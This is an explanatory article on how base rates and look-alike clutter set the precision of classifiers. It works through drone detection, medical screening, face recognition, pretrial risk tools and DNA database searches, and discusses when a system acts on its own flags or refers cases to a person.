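# How base rates and look-alikes determine where machines can safely judge on their own

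## Base rates, look-alikes and the errors they cause

A classifier sorts cases into those that belong to a category and those that do not, and flags the ones it puts in the category. Banks run classifiers on card payments to find fraud, hospitals on X-ray images to find tumours, and air defences on radar tracks to find missiles. How often the flags are right depends partly on the classifier and partly on where it runs, above all on how rare the real thing is there and how many harmless things resemble it. This matters most when a machine acts on its own flags, because nobody catches the wrong ones before it does.

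The effect of rarity surprises most people. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the standard puzzle. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a blood test for it never misses a case and correctly clears 99% of healthy people. If someone picked at random tests positive, the chance that they have the disease is only about 9%, because among 1,000 people, the one who is ill and about ten who are well will test positive.

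### One classifier in four settings

Suppose a classifier searches camera footage of the sky for small drones, which are its *targets*. A large gliding bird is a *look-alike*, a non-target that shares the features the classifier uses to recognise targets. Most other objects in the sky, such as airliners and clouds, have little in common with a drone.

*Clutter*, originally a military term, is the density of look-alikes per object, per area or per unit of time. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018), a survey of radar methods, uses the word for any buildings, vehicles, trees or terrain that dominate an image, while the narrower sense covers only background that resembles a target. For infrared cameras, *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists cloud edges, the sea surface and man-made objects among the causes of false alarms.

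The remaining measures are all shares of something, and most confusion about them comes from losing track of what they are shares of.

- The *base rate* is the share of all cases examined that are real targets. Medicine calls it prevalence.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of real targets that the classifier flags. For the drone classifier it is 95%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of non-targets that the classifier flags. Here it is 1% for ordinary objects and 20% for birds. Medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus this rate.
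- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real targets. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.
- The *likelihood ratio* is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. In a sky without birds it is 95, meaning that the classifier flags a drone 95 times as readily as it flags anything else.

In this example, the classifier examines 10,000 objects in each of four settings: a front line and a civil airport, each once without birds and once in the migration season, when birds make up half of the non-targets. The objects include 1,000 drones in each front-line setting and 10 in each airport setting.

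| Setting | Drones flagged | Drones missed | False alarms | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line, no birds | 950 | 50 | 90 | 1% | 91% | 98.6% |
| Airport, no birds | 9.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 1% | 9% | 99.0% |
| Front line, many birds | 950 | 50 | 945 | 10.5% | 50% | 90.1% |
| Airport, many birds | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1,049 | 10.5% | 0.9% | 89.5% |

The counts are averages over many runs, which is why they include half a drone. At the airport in the migration season, a guard who checked every alarm would find one drone in about 111 alarms.

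### Two ways to lose precision

With no birds in either place, the classifier's precision is 91% at the front line but only 9% at the airport. It still flags 1% of non-targets, but the airport has far fewer drones relative to those false alarms. This drop in precision is the base-rate effect. The clutter effect occurs when birds are added at the front line. Precision there drops to 50%, although the number of drones is the same, because the false positive rate rises from 1% to 10.5%.

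*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a rule for medical tests that shows how base rates and look-alikes each affect the odds that a flag is right. Those odds equal the odds that a case is a target before the test, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Over the front line without birds, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 95, which gives odds of about 10.6 to 1, or 91%. At the airport, the likelihood ratio is still 95, but the starting odds fall to 1 to 999. With birds over the front line, the starting odds are still 1 to 9, but the likelihood ratio falls to about 9, which gives even odds. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses the same rule to calculate the minimum likelihood ratio needed for any base rate and desired precision.

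The practical difference is that one can calculate the base-rate effect from the error rates and the new base rate. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked this on real data. Their detector scanned stock-index futures for the sharp price moves that follow economic announcements, and official calendars showed which detections were real. On the US central bank's meeting dates, all of which were real events, the detector produced no false detections. On first Fridays of the month, 82% of which brought a jobs report, 9% of its detections were false. On a wider set of business days, where 10.5% of candidates were real inflation releases, 82% of detections were false.

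The counts in the paper imply that the detector accepted 31% of the empty dates among the Fridays and 35% among the business days, so its false positive rate barely changed. Averaging its precision over the two easy calendars would have predicted 95.5% on the hard one. The measured precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% calculated from the base rate and error rates. The detector was also poor, with a false positive rate of about a third, but this could not show up on the central bank's calendar, which had no empty dates. The study covers one financial instrument and one type of detector, but the arithmetic it confirms applies generally.

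The effect of clutter can't be calculated this way, because the old test contains no information about look-alikes that were absent from it. Face recognition gives an unusually clear example of how look-alikes raise the error rate. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, a report by the US standards institute NIST, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) set each algorithm so that it wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of different people of the same sex. When they tested pairs of twins, five of the better algorithms wrongly matched 3% to 16% of different-sex twins, 78% to 85% of same-sex fraternal twins and more than 99% of identical twins. The error rate for identical twins was nearly 10,000 times the rate the algorithms had been set to.

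Whether something is a look-alike depends on the classifier as well as on the object. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 25 people, given unlimited time, told identical twins apart with 93% accuracy on average, often by moles, scars and freckles. Current face matchers, which do not use skin marks, reach just over 76% on the paper's own set of celebrity twins. The two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different images. Still, images often contain the information needed to tell twins apart, and a classifier that used it would find fewer look-alikes in the same crowd.

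Outside a worked example, the two effects are rarely this easy to separate. Few markers are specific to one disease, as Usher-Smith and colleagues point out, so false positives come from conditions similar to the target disease. A blood marker for heart failure, for example, also rises in kidney failure. A specialist clinic therefore has both a high base rate and many look-alikes among the patients without the disease. In one of the team's simulations, as the disease became rarer, specificity improved because fewer healthy people had results near the cut-off, but sensitivity got worse.

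In their hypothetical example, a family doctor reads a study in which a test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and specificity. The study compared infected hospital patients with people attending an orthopaedic clinic, who were unlikely to resemble them. At a base rate of 10%, those figures give a precision of 78%. In a study of the general population, the same test has 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which gives a precision of 50% at the same base rate. The whole drop therefore comes from the error rates, and correcting only for the base rate would have missed it.

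### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, is the figure vendors like to advertise. In the table, it rises from 98.6% to 99.0% between the birdless front line and the birdless airport, even though precision collapses, because nearly everything over the airport is an easy non-target. A device that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate there. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) likewise notes that a model for predicting rare events can be 99% accurate without finding any of them.

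According to Scientific American, Welsh police used face-recognition software to scan about 170,000 fans at a 2017 football final in Cardiff. The software flagged 2,470 people as possible persons of interest, and 2,297 of them were false matches. That is about 1.4% of the crowd but 93% of the flags, and an officer deciding how much to trust a flag needs the second figure.

A change in the base rate can reverse which of two classifiers is better to use. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-made images with a combination of several. If 1% of images are synthetic, a plausible share for a general content stream according to the paper, the single detector's precision is 57% and the combination's is 13%, because the combination's false positive rate is about nine times as high.

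Accuracy itself may also drop in a new setting. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose content, and the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing. The published figures do not separate false alarms from misses, so one cannot tell how much of the failure was due to look-alikes, but they do show why a buyer should ask what the test cases were. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, a benchmark for matching company records, Gupta (2026) warns that testing only against random non-matches overstates precision, and so includes deliberately similar ones.

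### Misses and the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score and flag cases that score above a *threshold*. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this tradeoff with breast cancer. With evidence of the same quality, a strict threshold might catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women, while a lenient one might catch 95% and wrongly flag 50%.

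The base rate determines how many more false alarms a lenient threshold causes for each extra cancer it finds. If 50 women in 10,000 have cancer, the lenient threshold finds seven or eight more of them but also flags nearly 3,000 more healthy women. If half of the 10,000 have cancer, it finds 750 more and flags 1,500 more healthy women. Swets and colleagues therefore recommend a lower threshold where targets are common or where missing one is especially harmful.

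Misses matter as well as precision. Over the front line, the drone classifier misses 50 drones in every setting, and a threshold high enough to stop false alarms from birds would let more through. For identical twins, Hanaoka and colleagues considered raising the threshold impractical, since the algorithms would then reject genuine matches at "operationally useless levels". In medicine, a miss can mean that treatment comes too late, and *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a paper on measuring diagnostic tests, treats the question of which error is worse as clinical rather than statistical. Low precision can be acceptable when a false alarm does little harm, as with fire alarms, which few people would remove even though most are false.

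### Acting and referring

Suppose the drone classifier controls a radio jammer. If a flag switches the jammer on, the system exercises *autonomous judgment*, meaning its classification triggers a consequence without a person first confirming that case. If a guard first checks the object through binoculars, the system only refers the case. The guard's check is a *confirmation step*, a second test or human review between a flag and its consequence. A second sensor could also serve as the confirmation step, but the system would still be judging autonomously because no person would have checked the case. At the birdless airport, the classifier raises about 100 false alarms per 10,000 objects with or without the guard. The automatic system would jam those 100 harmless objects, while the guard would check them unnecessarily.

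Official labels do not always follow this distinction. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to billing terms, sorts medical AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, divides the autonomous class into levels. At the lowest level, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options that a clinician must put into effect, which amounts to a referral. At the highest level, the software starts treatment and a clinician must step in to contest it.

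Whether a decision counts as automated in law depends on whether people check the machine's output or simply follow it. The UK provision on *Automated decision-making* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the court treated the agency's score as itself a decision, because a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

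Even a diligent reviewer has to judge the cases the machine got wrong. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) finds that how well people catch false face matches depends on the algorithm and how strictly its operators have set the threshold. That is plausible, since a strict threshold removes the easy errors and leaves the reviewer with the closest look-alikes.

A system may also act on its own in some settings and refer cases to a person in others. Its *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions it is designed for, and it should not run outside them. For the automatic jammer, the conditions might be daylight, a front-line sector and no bird migration. In the other three settings, the same classifier could still call the guard.

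### Comparing fraud, moderation, screening and targeting

Swets and colleagues list together the questions of whether a cancer is present, whether a tax return justifies an audit and whether a plane intends to attack a ship. In each case, someone must answer yes or no from ambiguous evidence, and the evidence from targets overlaps with the evidence from everything else. Base rates and look-alikes therefore affect precision by the same arithmetic in a bank, on a social network, in a clinic and in an air-defence battery. This is enough to justify comparing evidence across fields.

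The consequences of a false alarm vary more from one use to another. A bank that blocks an honest payment can usually release it after a phone call, and a platform can restore a deleted post, though a wrongful report to the police is harder to take back. An unnecessary biopsy or a missile launch cannot be undone. US Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A precision of 50% might be tolerable for blocking payments that the bank can release within minutes, but it would be indefensible for a weapon that fires by itself.

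In some of these fields, unlike in tumour detection, people try to defeat the detector. Fraudsters probe a bank's rules, people who share illegal images alter the files, and armies use camouflage and decoys. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar target recognition, lists jamming and deliberately misleading inputs among the conditions that a system must withstand. Disguise lowers sensitivity, and decoys let an opponent add look-alikes at will. Error rates from last year's cases are therefore a weaker guide to next year's than they would be in a clinic, even if the base rate has stayed the same.

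## What probability theory proves about rare targets and common look-alikes

The odds that a flag is right equal the starting odds times the classifier's likelihood ratio. To reach a chosen precision, a classifier therefore needs a likelihood ratio of at least the odds at that precision divided by the starting odds. This is true of any classifier, including a person, and the required ratio rises steeply as targets become rarer.

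### The likelihood ratio that a given precision requires

Let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity and q the false positive rate. Of all cases, a share s·p are targets that the classifier flags, and a share q·(1 − p) are non-targets that it flags. By Bayes' theorem, precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = s·p / [s·p + q·(1 − p)]

Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds that a flag is right, (s/q)·p/(1 − p). For precision to reach a level a, these odds must be at least a/(1 − a). Since s/q is the likelihood ratio (LR), this means

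LR ≥ [a/(1 − a)] · [(1 − p)/p]

| Base rate | LR for 50% precision | LR for 90% precision | LR for 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 891 |
| 1% | 99 | 891 | 9,801 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 8,991 | 98,901 |
| 0.001% | 99,999 | 899,991 | 9,899,901 |

Better sensitivity can raise the likelihood ratio only so far, because sensitivity can't exceed 100%. A classifier that finds half the targets can at most double its likelihood ratio by finding the rest, and any further gain has to come from a lower false positive rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, a precision of 90% requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 9,000 even if the classifier never misses a target, and confirming a rate that low takes a very large test.

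Meehl and Rosen (1955) made this point about psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They argued that a test must produce more correct decisions than relying on base rates alone, and complained that their field almost never reported base rates. When targets are a minority, relying on base rates alone means never flagging anyone. A test gets more cases right than that policy only if more than half of the people it flags are targets, so their requirement is the same as the 50% column of the table. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen had noticed colleagues treating the sensitivity of a sign as if it were its precision.

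Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the theorem to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The example is a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the software catches every intrusion, it needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If sensitivity drops to 70%, precision falls only to 58%, but if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000 instead, precision falls to about 2%. Axelsson had to guess the number of intrusions, but even if there were ten times as many, that 2% would rise only to 17%.

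Pollanen calls the requirement the "Likelihood Ratio Wall" and applies it to the tools that US courts use to decide whom to hold before trial. In most jurisdictions, police rearrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony. At 3%, a "high risk" flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, while current tools reach roughly 2 to 6. One of them, COMPAS, had a ratio of 4.3 in records from Broward County, Florida. Its precision there reached 47% because the data defined violent reoffending more broadly, giving a base rate of 17.3%. At a base rate of 3%, the same ratio would give a precision of 12%.

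One objection is that the true base rate may be higher than the rate among people released, because judges detain the people they consider most dangerous and nobody observes what those people would have done. Pollanen says this makes the analysis more conservative, but a higher base rate lowers the required ratio, which makes the analysis less conservative. The paper's better reply is that the gap is too wide for this to matter much. Doubling the base rate to 6% still leaves a required ratio of about 16.

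### Why recalibrating scores does not help

Many classifiers produce scores that look like probabilities but are too high or too low. Recalibration adjusts the scores so that, for example, about 20% of the cases scored at 20% are targets. Pollanen proves that recalibration does not change the likelihood ratio, although it is a natural remedy when a classifier is moved to a setting where targets are rarer.

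Suppose three people score 40, 60 and 80, and the threshold is 50. Recalibration might turn the scores into 4%, 9% and 20%, and the threshold into 6%. The system still flags the second and third person. The same holds for any number of people, so sensitivity, the false positive rate and their ratio stay the same. The only requirement is that recalibration preserves the order of the scores. Some standard methods merge neighbouring scores, which removes a few possible thresholds without creating better ones.

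Recalibration is still useful, because an operator who sees "9%" instead of "60%" has a reason not to act on the flag alone. The theorem also covers only a single adjustment applied to every case. Separate adjustments for summer and winter could change how cases from the two seasons rank against each other, which could raise the likelihood ratio. The improvement would come from information about the season, which the original score left out.

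A stricter threshold usually raises the likelihood ratio but also causes more misses. Pollanen accepts that the most widely used pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, could exceed 50% precision at a 3% base rate, but the cutoff would have to be so extreme that the tool would miss most of the people who go on to offend.

### The threshold with the lowest cost

Signal detection theory, the study of decisions based on noisy evidence, shows where to set the threshold. Let f₁(x) be how often targets receive the score x, and f₀(x) how often non-targets do. The odds that a case with that score is a target are [f₁(x)/f₀(x)]·[p/(1 − p)]. Flagging the case risks the cost of a false alarm, C_F, and ignoring it risks the cost of a miss, C_M. Flagging is cheaper on average when the odds exceed C_F/C_M, which is to say when

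f₁(x)/f₀(x) > [(1 − p)/p] · [C_F/C_M]

The left side is the likelihood ratio of a single score, while the earlier bound applied to all flagged cases together. The right side is the base-rate term from that bound, multiplied by the ratio of the losses from the two errors.

Suppose non-targets' scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and targets' scores follow the same curve centered on 3. This is a good classifier, since a random target outscores a random non-target 98% of the time. The left side becomes e^(3x − 4.5), so the best threshold is 1.5 plus a third of the natural logarithm of the right side. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, this gives the following results.

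| Base rate | Best threshold | Targets missed | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 7% | 6.7% | 93% |
| 10% | 2.23 | 22% | 1.3% | 87% |
| 1% | 3.03 | 51% | 0.12% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 3.80 | 79% | 0.007% | 75% |

The system in the last row finds 211 of the 1,000 targets among a million cases and raises 72 false alarms. It makes 861 errors, only 14% fewer than the 1,000 that a system would make if it never flagged anything. If the operator had left the threshold at 1.50, the system would have found 933 targets and raised nearly 67,000 false alarms.

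The two errors are seldom equally harmful. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold at a 0.1% base rate falls to 2.27. The system then misses 23% of targets, and 6% of its flags are correct. This could be acceptable if the system refers cases to a guard, who can check each flag with a glance through binoculars. If the system acts by itself, each false alarm does far more harm, so the best threshold is higher and the system finds fewer targets. When targets are rare, a threshold high enough for the system to act alone may make it miss too many to be worth running.

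The exact figures depend on the assumption that scores follow normal curves, especially in the tails. Under that assumption, only about 7 in 100,000 non-targets score above a threshold of 3.80. If real non-targets produce extreme scores more often than that, a high score is weaker evidence of a target than the formula implies.

### How a few look-alikes can dominate the errors

So far every non-target has come from the same curve. A simple model of clutter splits them into two groups. If look-alikes make up a share w of non-targets, and the classifier flags them at a rate q_L and the rest at a rate q_R, then

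q = w·q_L + (1 − w)·q_R

When birds are half of the non-targets, this gives the drone classifier's 10.5% (half of 20% plus half of 1%). Rare look-alikes can also matter. Birds cause half of that classifier's false alarms when they make up only about 5% of non-targets. In NIST's face recognition tests, nearly every pair of identical twins caused a false match, so adding one such pair to every 10,000 comparisons would roughly double the false matches.

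Look-alikes also change the threshold calculation. Suppose that, in the normal-curve example with a base rate of 0.1% and equal costs, 1% of the non-targets are replaced with look-alikes whose scores centre on 2. At the old threshold of 3.80, false alarms rise from 72 to about 430 per million cases, and precision falls from 75% to 33%. Resetting the threshold barely helps, because at the new optimum of about 4.85 the system misses 97% of targets, even though 99% of the non-targets are as easy to tell from targets as before.

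Once someone has measured the error rate on birds, the formula gives the false positive rate for any share of birds among non-targets. The error rate on an untested look-alike, such as a kite, is unknown, and the classifier might flag every one. If kites made up 1% of non-targets, they could add one percentage point to the false positive rate, which at a 0.1% base rate would by itself limit precision to about 9%.

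Pollanen describes a case in which the authorities create the look-alikes. Many pretrial tools count recorded risk factors, such as earlier arrests. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, residents who would never commit a violent offence collect more of these records and come to resemble people who would. In a worked example with ten risk factors, two groups have the same 3% base rate, and the tool flags 62% of future offenders in each. Each factor appears in 15% of the people who will not offend in the first group and 35% of those in the second. As a result, the false positive rate is 1.1% in the first group and 14.8% in the second, and the precision is 64% in the first and 11% in the second.

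This example assumes that heavier policing adds nothing to the records of actual offenders. When Pollanen relaxes that assumption somewhat, the precision gap narrows from about sixfold to fivefold. In the Broward County data, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants and 2.9 times the false positive rate. These figures fit the model, but they do not show that policing caused the difference.

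### Counting false alarms by area and time

To predict how many false alarms a system will raise, one also needs to know how many non-targets it will meet. For a system that watches a stretch of ground or sky,

expected false alarms = density × area × time × rate per object

where density is the number of non-targets that appear per unit of area and time. If two large birds an hour appear over each square kilometre, a system watching 50 square kilometres meets 2,400 birds a day. At a rate of 20%, it raises 480 false alarms. The number of drones does not enter the formula, so an operator can estimate the false alarms before any drone has appeared.

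False alarms therefore grow with the area searched, even when the number of targets does not. Someone who doubles the search area for a single drone doubles the false alarms and still has one drone to find. The same is true of a face search, where each extra person in the database adds another chance of a false match.

The false positive rate has to refer to the same unit as the density. Suppose a classifier examines each bird in 100 video frames and wrongly flags 1% of frames. If the errors were independent, it would flag 63% of birds at least once. If the same few birds caused all the errors, it would flag only about 1% of birds. So Axelsson groups every ten log records into one event. The site then has 100,000 events a day, and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms a day.

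### Matching any of many attributes

Collecting more facts about each case can also increase false alarms, if the system flags anyone who matches enough of them. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that checks each person against 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as having visited a certain place. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is 0.005 to the power of 15, or about 3 in 10³⁵, but the chance of matching any 15 of the 1,000 is far higher.

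However, the system flags anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000 attributes, and there are roughly 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15. An innocent person matches five on average. The number of matches closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, which gives an innocent person a 0.0226% chance of matching 15 or more. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226 of them. If the city also had ten real targets and the system caught them all, about 4% of its flags would be right.

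The number of innocent people flagged depends heavily on how many attributes the system tracks. If it tracked 2,000 attributes and kept the threshold at 15, innocent people would match ten on average, and it would flag about 83,000 of them per million. Correlation between attributes has a similar effect. Suppose the original 1,000 attributes came in 200 groups of five that always occur together, as might happen with visits to neighbouring shops. Innocent people would still match five attributes on average, but matching three groups would be enough to reach 15, and the system would flag about 80,000 innocent people per million.

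Pollanen concludes that adjusting the threshold cannot prevent failure beyond a critical scale, assuming that data grow exponentially and thresholds don't keep up. In the original example, raising the threshold from 15 to 20 would leave about one false alert per three million people. Whether the system would then be usable depends on how many attributes real targets match, which the model does not specify. Pollanen also acknowledges having no data from working surveillance systems to test the predictions.

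### The dispute over DNA database searches

In a simpler search of this kind, police compare a DNA profile from a crime scene with those of n people in a database, and exactly one person matches. Let m be the probability that an innocent person would match by chance. If the police had already suspected this person, the likelihood ratio of the match would be 1/m. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether finding the person through a search makes the evidence weaker.

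The statistician Anders Stockmarr argued in 1999 that searching a database of n people weakens the evidence of a match by a factor of n. Storvik and Egeland (2006) explain in *The DNA database search controversy revisited* that he objected to the hypothesis "this person left the sample" because investigators choose it only after seeing who matches. He preferred the hypothesis that someone in the database left the sample, which investigators can state before the search. Its likelihood ratio is 1/(n·m). The US National Research Council had reached the same figure, in the *Statistical Issues* chapter of its National Academies report, by arguing that n comparisons give n chances of a match.

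Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, had argued that a search makes the evidence slightly stronger, because it also rules out the other people in the database. They imagined a database of everyone on earth, in which a single match would identify the source for certain. Stockmarr's kind of reasoning would make that match worthless, because the search was bound to find someone. They also pointed out that, by that reasoning, a defence lawyer could weaken a sound match by demanding further searches that turned up nobody else. Balding (2002), in *The DNA database search controversy*, says that both Stockmarr and the Council are wrong.

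Both sides use valid likelihood ratios, but for different hypotheses with different prior odds. Suppose that ten million people (N) are equally likely to have left the sample, one million of them (n) are in the database, and m is one in ten million. The prior odds that the matching person is the source are about 1 to 10 million. Storvik and Egeland give the likelihood ratio for this hypothesis as [1 + (n − 1)/(N − n)]/m, which is about 11 million here, so the resulting odds are 1.11 to 1. For Stockmarr's hypothesis, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 10, which gives the same odds. Either way, the probability that this person left the sample is 53%.

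It is an error to multiply one side's ratio by the other side's prior odds. *DNA database matches* (2020) likewise treats the mathematics as settled in principle, with the remaining question being which ratio to report.

Storvik and Egeland also explain why Stockmarr's figure looks like a measure of error. In the example, about 8% of all such searches would end in a single match to an innocent person, which is close to n·m, or 10%. But among the searches that end in a single match, 47% would point to an innocent person. A court needs the 47% figure because it sees only cases with a match.

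Pollanen calls the dispute unresolved and proposes that each side is right in its own setting. With modern DNA profiles, m is around one in a trillion, so chance matches are negligible even in a database of millions. In a search for any 15 of 1,000 attributes, chance matches far outnumber real ones. This distinction is a good guide to when the size of a search matters in practice, but it isn't needed to reconcile the two likelihood ratios, because both ratios lead to the same odds in either setting.

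Balding and Donnelly acknowledge that these calculations leave out laboratory mistakes. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 10,000 comparisons, the likelihood ratio of a reported match cannot exceed 10,000, however rare the profile is. Balding and Donnelly also warn that the overall case may be weak even when the DNA evidence is strong, because a suspect found by a search may have nothing else linking them to the crime.

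### When a second test helps

When a confirmation test's errors are independent of the first test's, the two likelihood ratios multiply. At the birdless airport, where 10 of 10,000 objects are drones, the drone classifier has a likelihood ratio of 95 and a precision of 9%. Suppose that a second, independent test has the same error rates, and the system acts only when both tests flag an object. The combined ratio is 95 × 95, or 9,025, and precision rises to 90%. The system also misses a few more drones, because only 90% of them are flagged by both tests.

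Independence is a strong condition, and look-alikes easily break it. The second test is useful only to the extent that it separates targets from non-targets *among the cases the first test flagged*. In the migration season, 95% of the first test's false alarms at the airport are birds, so a second test has to be good at rejecting birds. The table compares three second tests under these conditions, each with a sensitivity of 95%. The first one listed repeats the original test's verdict. The other two make errors independently of the original test on any given kind of object.

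| Second test at the airport in the migration season | Drones found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 1,049 | 0.9% |
| Same camera and software, which repeats the first verdict | 9.5 | 1,049 | 0.9% |
| Another camera, which flags 20% of birds and 1% of other objects | 9.0 | 200 | 4% |
| A radio receiver, which flags 1% of birds and 1% of other objects | 9.0 | 10.5 | 46% |

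The second camera does worse than its test results suggest. Its overall likelihood ratio in this setting is about 9, like the first camera's, but it drops to 5 after the first camera has passed along mostly birds. The receiver does better because birds do not transmit control signals. It keeps nearly its full likelihood ratio, as long as birds that fool the camera are no more likely than other birds to coincide with a stray radio signal.

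The same reasoning applies when the second test is a person. A reviewer who looks at the same blurred image as the classifier may be fooled by the same features, while one who can zoom in, call the customer or order another scan adds new evidence. The number of checks a case has passed is therefore of little use unless we know what each check can detect that the earlier ones missed.

### Overlap that no classifier can remove

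Sometimes the sensor does not record what separates a target from a look-alike. If a camera shows a distant drone and a distant bird as the same three grey pixels, every classifier that receives only those pixels must treat them alike. The likelihood ratio between the two is 1, and neither more training data nor a larger model can change it.

Suppose that for every target there are g look-alikes that produce exactly the same kinds of record. Any rule based on those records flags the same share of look-alikes as of targets, so its precision is at most 1/(1 + g). With nine such look-alikes per target, precision cannot exceed 10% at any threshold. If the rule also flags other non-targets, precision falls further.

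Partial overlap also leaves errors that no classifier can avoid if it uses only the score. With the two normal curves and equally common targets and non-targets, the best possible rule still gets 7% of cases wrong. But if the score is computed from an image, it may leave out details that would help tell targets from non-targets, and part of the overlap then comes from the software.

A face matcher that confuses twins may be ignoring moles it could learn to use, or its photographs may be too blurred to show them. We can't tell which problem a system has from a high error rate alone. If people or other programs do much better on the same records, at least some of the overlap between targets and look-alikes can be removed. If they all fail, the records may lack the information, or nobody may have found it yet.

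### What the proofs leave open

The precision formula requires only that its three inputs describe the same cases, so it applies to both neural networks and human experts. Most of its failures in practice come from combining a sensitivity measured in one place with a false positive rate or base rate from another. The threshold rule also assumes that each error does a fixed amount of harm, which is false if, say, the hundredth false alarm makes a guard ignore the next real alarm. None of the formulas accounts for an opponent who studies the system and deliberately changes its error rates.

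The bound also does not rule out a high likelihood ratio. DNA profiling, with ratios around a trillion when the laboratory makes no mistakes, far exceeds the ratio required in every row of the first table. Pollanen doubts that pretrial tools will improve nearly as much as they need to, because they rely on criminal histories and administrative records that researchers have already studied extensively. That judgment is reasonable for this kind of data, but a new kind of evidence could overturn it.

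Context can help as much as better features. Suppose airport staff receive a credible report of a drone, and one object in ten near the reported spot is then a drone instead of one in 1,000. The likelihood ratio needed for 90% precision falls from 8,991 to 81. If there are no birds in the sky, the drone classifier's likelihood ratio of 95 is now enough, and its flags near that spot are as reliable as those at the front line. A system that acted only after such reports could be precise, but it would miss every unreported drone.

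The report works like an extra test with a likelihood ratio of 111, because it moves the odds from 1:999 to 1:9. It must therefore be independent of the classifier, like any other second test. If the classifier already uses such reports, adding them to the base rate counts them twice. And if the caller saw a large gliding bird, the report and the camera may both be wrong about the same bird.

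## Tests of the same classifier in easy and hard surroundings

The formulas give a classifier's precision once someone has measured its error rates, but only experiments can show how much those rates change with the surroundings. The cleanest experiments keep the classifier fixed and vary what it examines. Military researchers were doing this with human observers by the early 1980s to find out how sharp an image had to be for someone to pick out a vehicle.

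### Measuring clutter

In *Detection Performance in Clutter with Variable Resolution* (1983), Schmieder and Weathersby asked observers to find military targets on a television monitor against simulated natural and man-made backgrounds. To measure clutter, they divided each scene into cells about the size of the target, calculated how much the brightness varied within each cell (its standard deviation) and averaged the results. The signal-to-clutter ratio is the strength of the target's signal divided by this average. It is higher for a vehicle on a smooth field than for the same vehicle in patchy woodland.

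Even with unlimited time, the observers needed a resolution of nearly six line pairs across the target, or about 12 pixels, to detect it reliably at low ratios. At high ratios, they needed less than a quarter of a line pair. For a given camera, the resolution on a target is inversely proportional to its distance. If haze is ignored, a vehicle that observers could detect 24 km away on plain ground would have to be within about 1 km in heavy clutter.

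A detection rate means little without the corresponding false alarm rate. Doll and Schmieder (1993) concluded in *Observer false alarm effects on detection in clutter* that the required resolution depends significantly on the false alarm probability when clutter is moderate or high. *Target acquisition and false alarms in clutter* reports that experienced observers raised false alarms at a fairly constant rate while searching, until they reached a "saturation time" and stopped. Their success in finding targets closely followed the signal-to-clutter ratio.

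Researchers later applied such measures to machines. *Signal to clutter measurement and ATR performance* (1998) points out that developers had spent more than 20 years testing automatic target recognition on images that varied widely in difficulty, but had graded that difficulty only coarsely. The paper relates a signal-to-clutter measure directly to detection, recognition and false alarm rates. Geilhufe (2019) describes a model that estimates performance in sonar searches for mines, partly from data recorded during the search. The model uses image quality and the complexity of the seabed background, so an operator can learn that a stretch of seabed is too difficult while the vehicle is still there.

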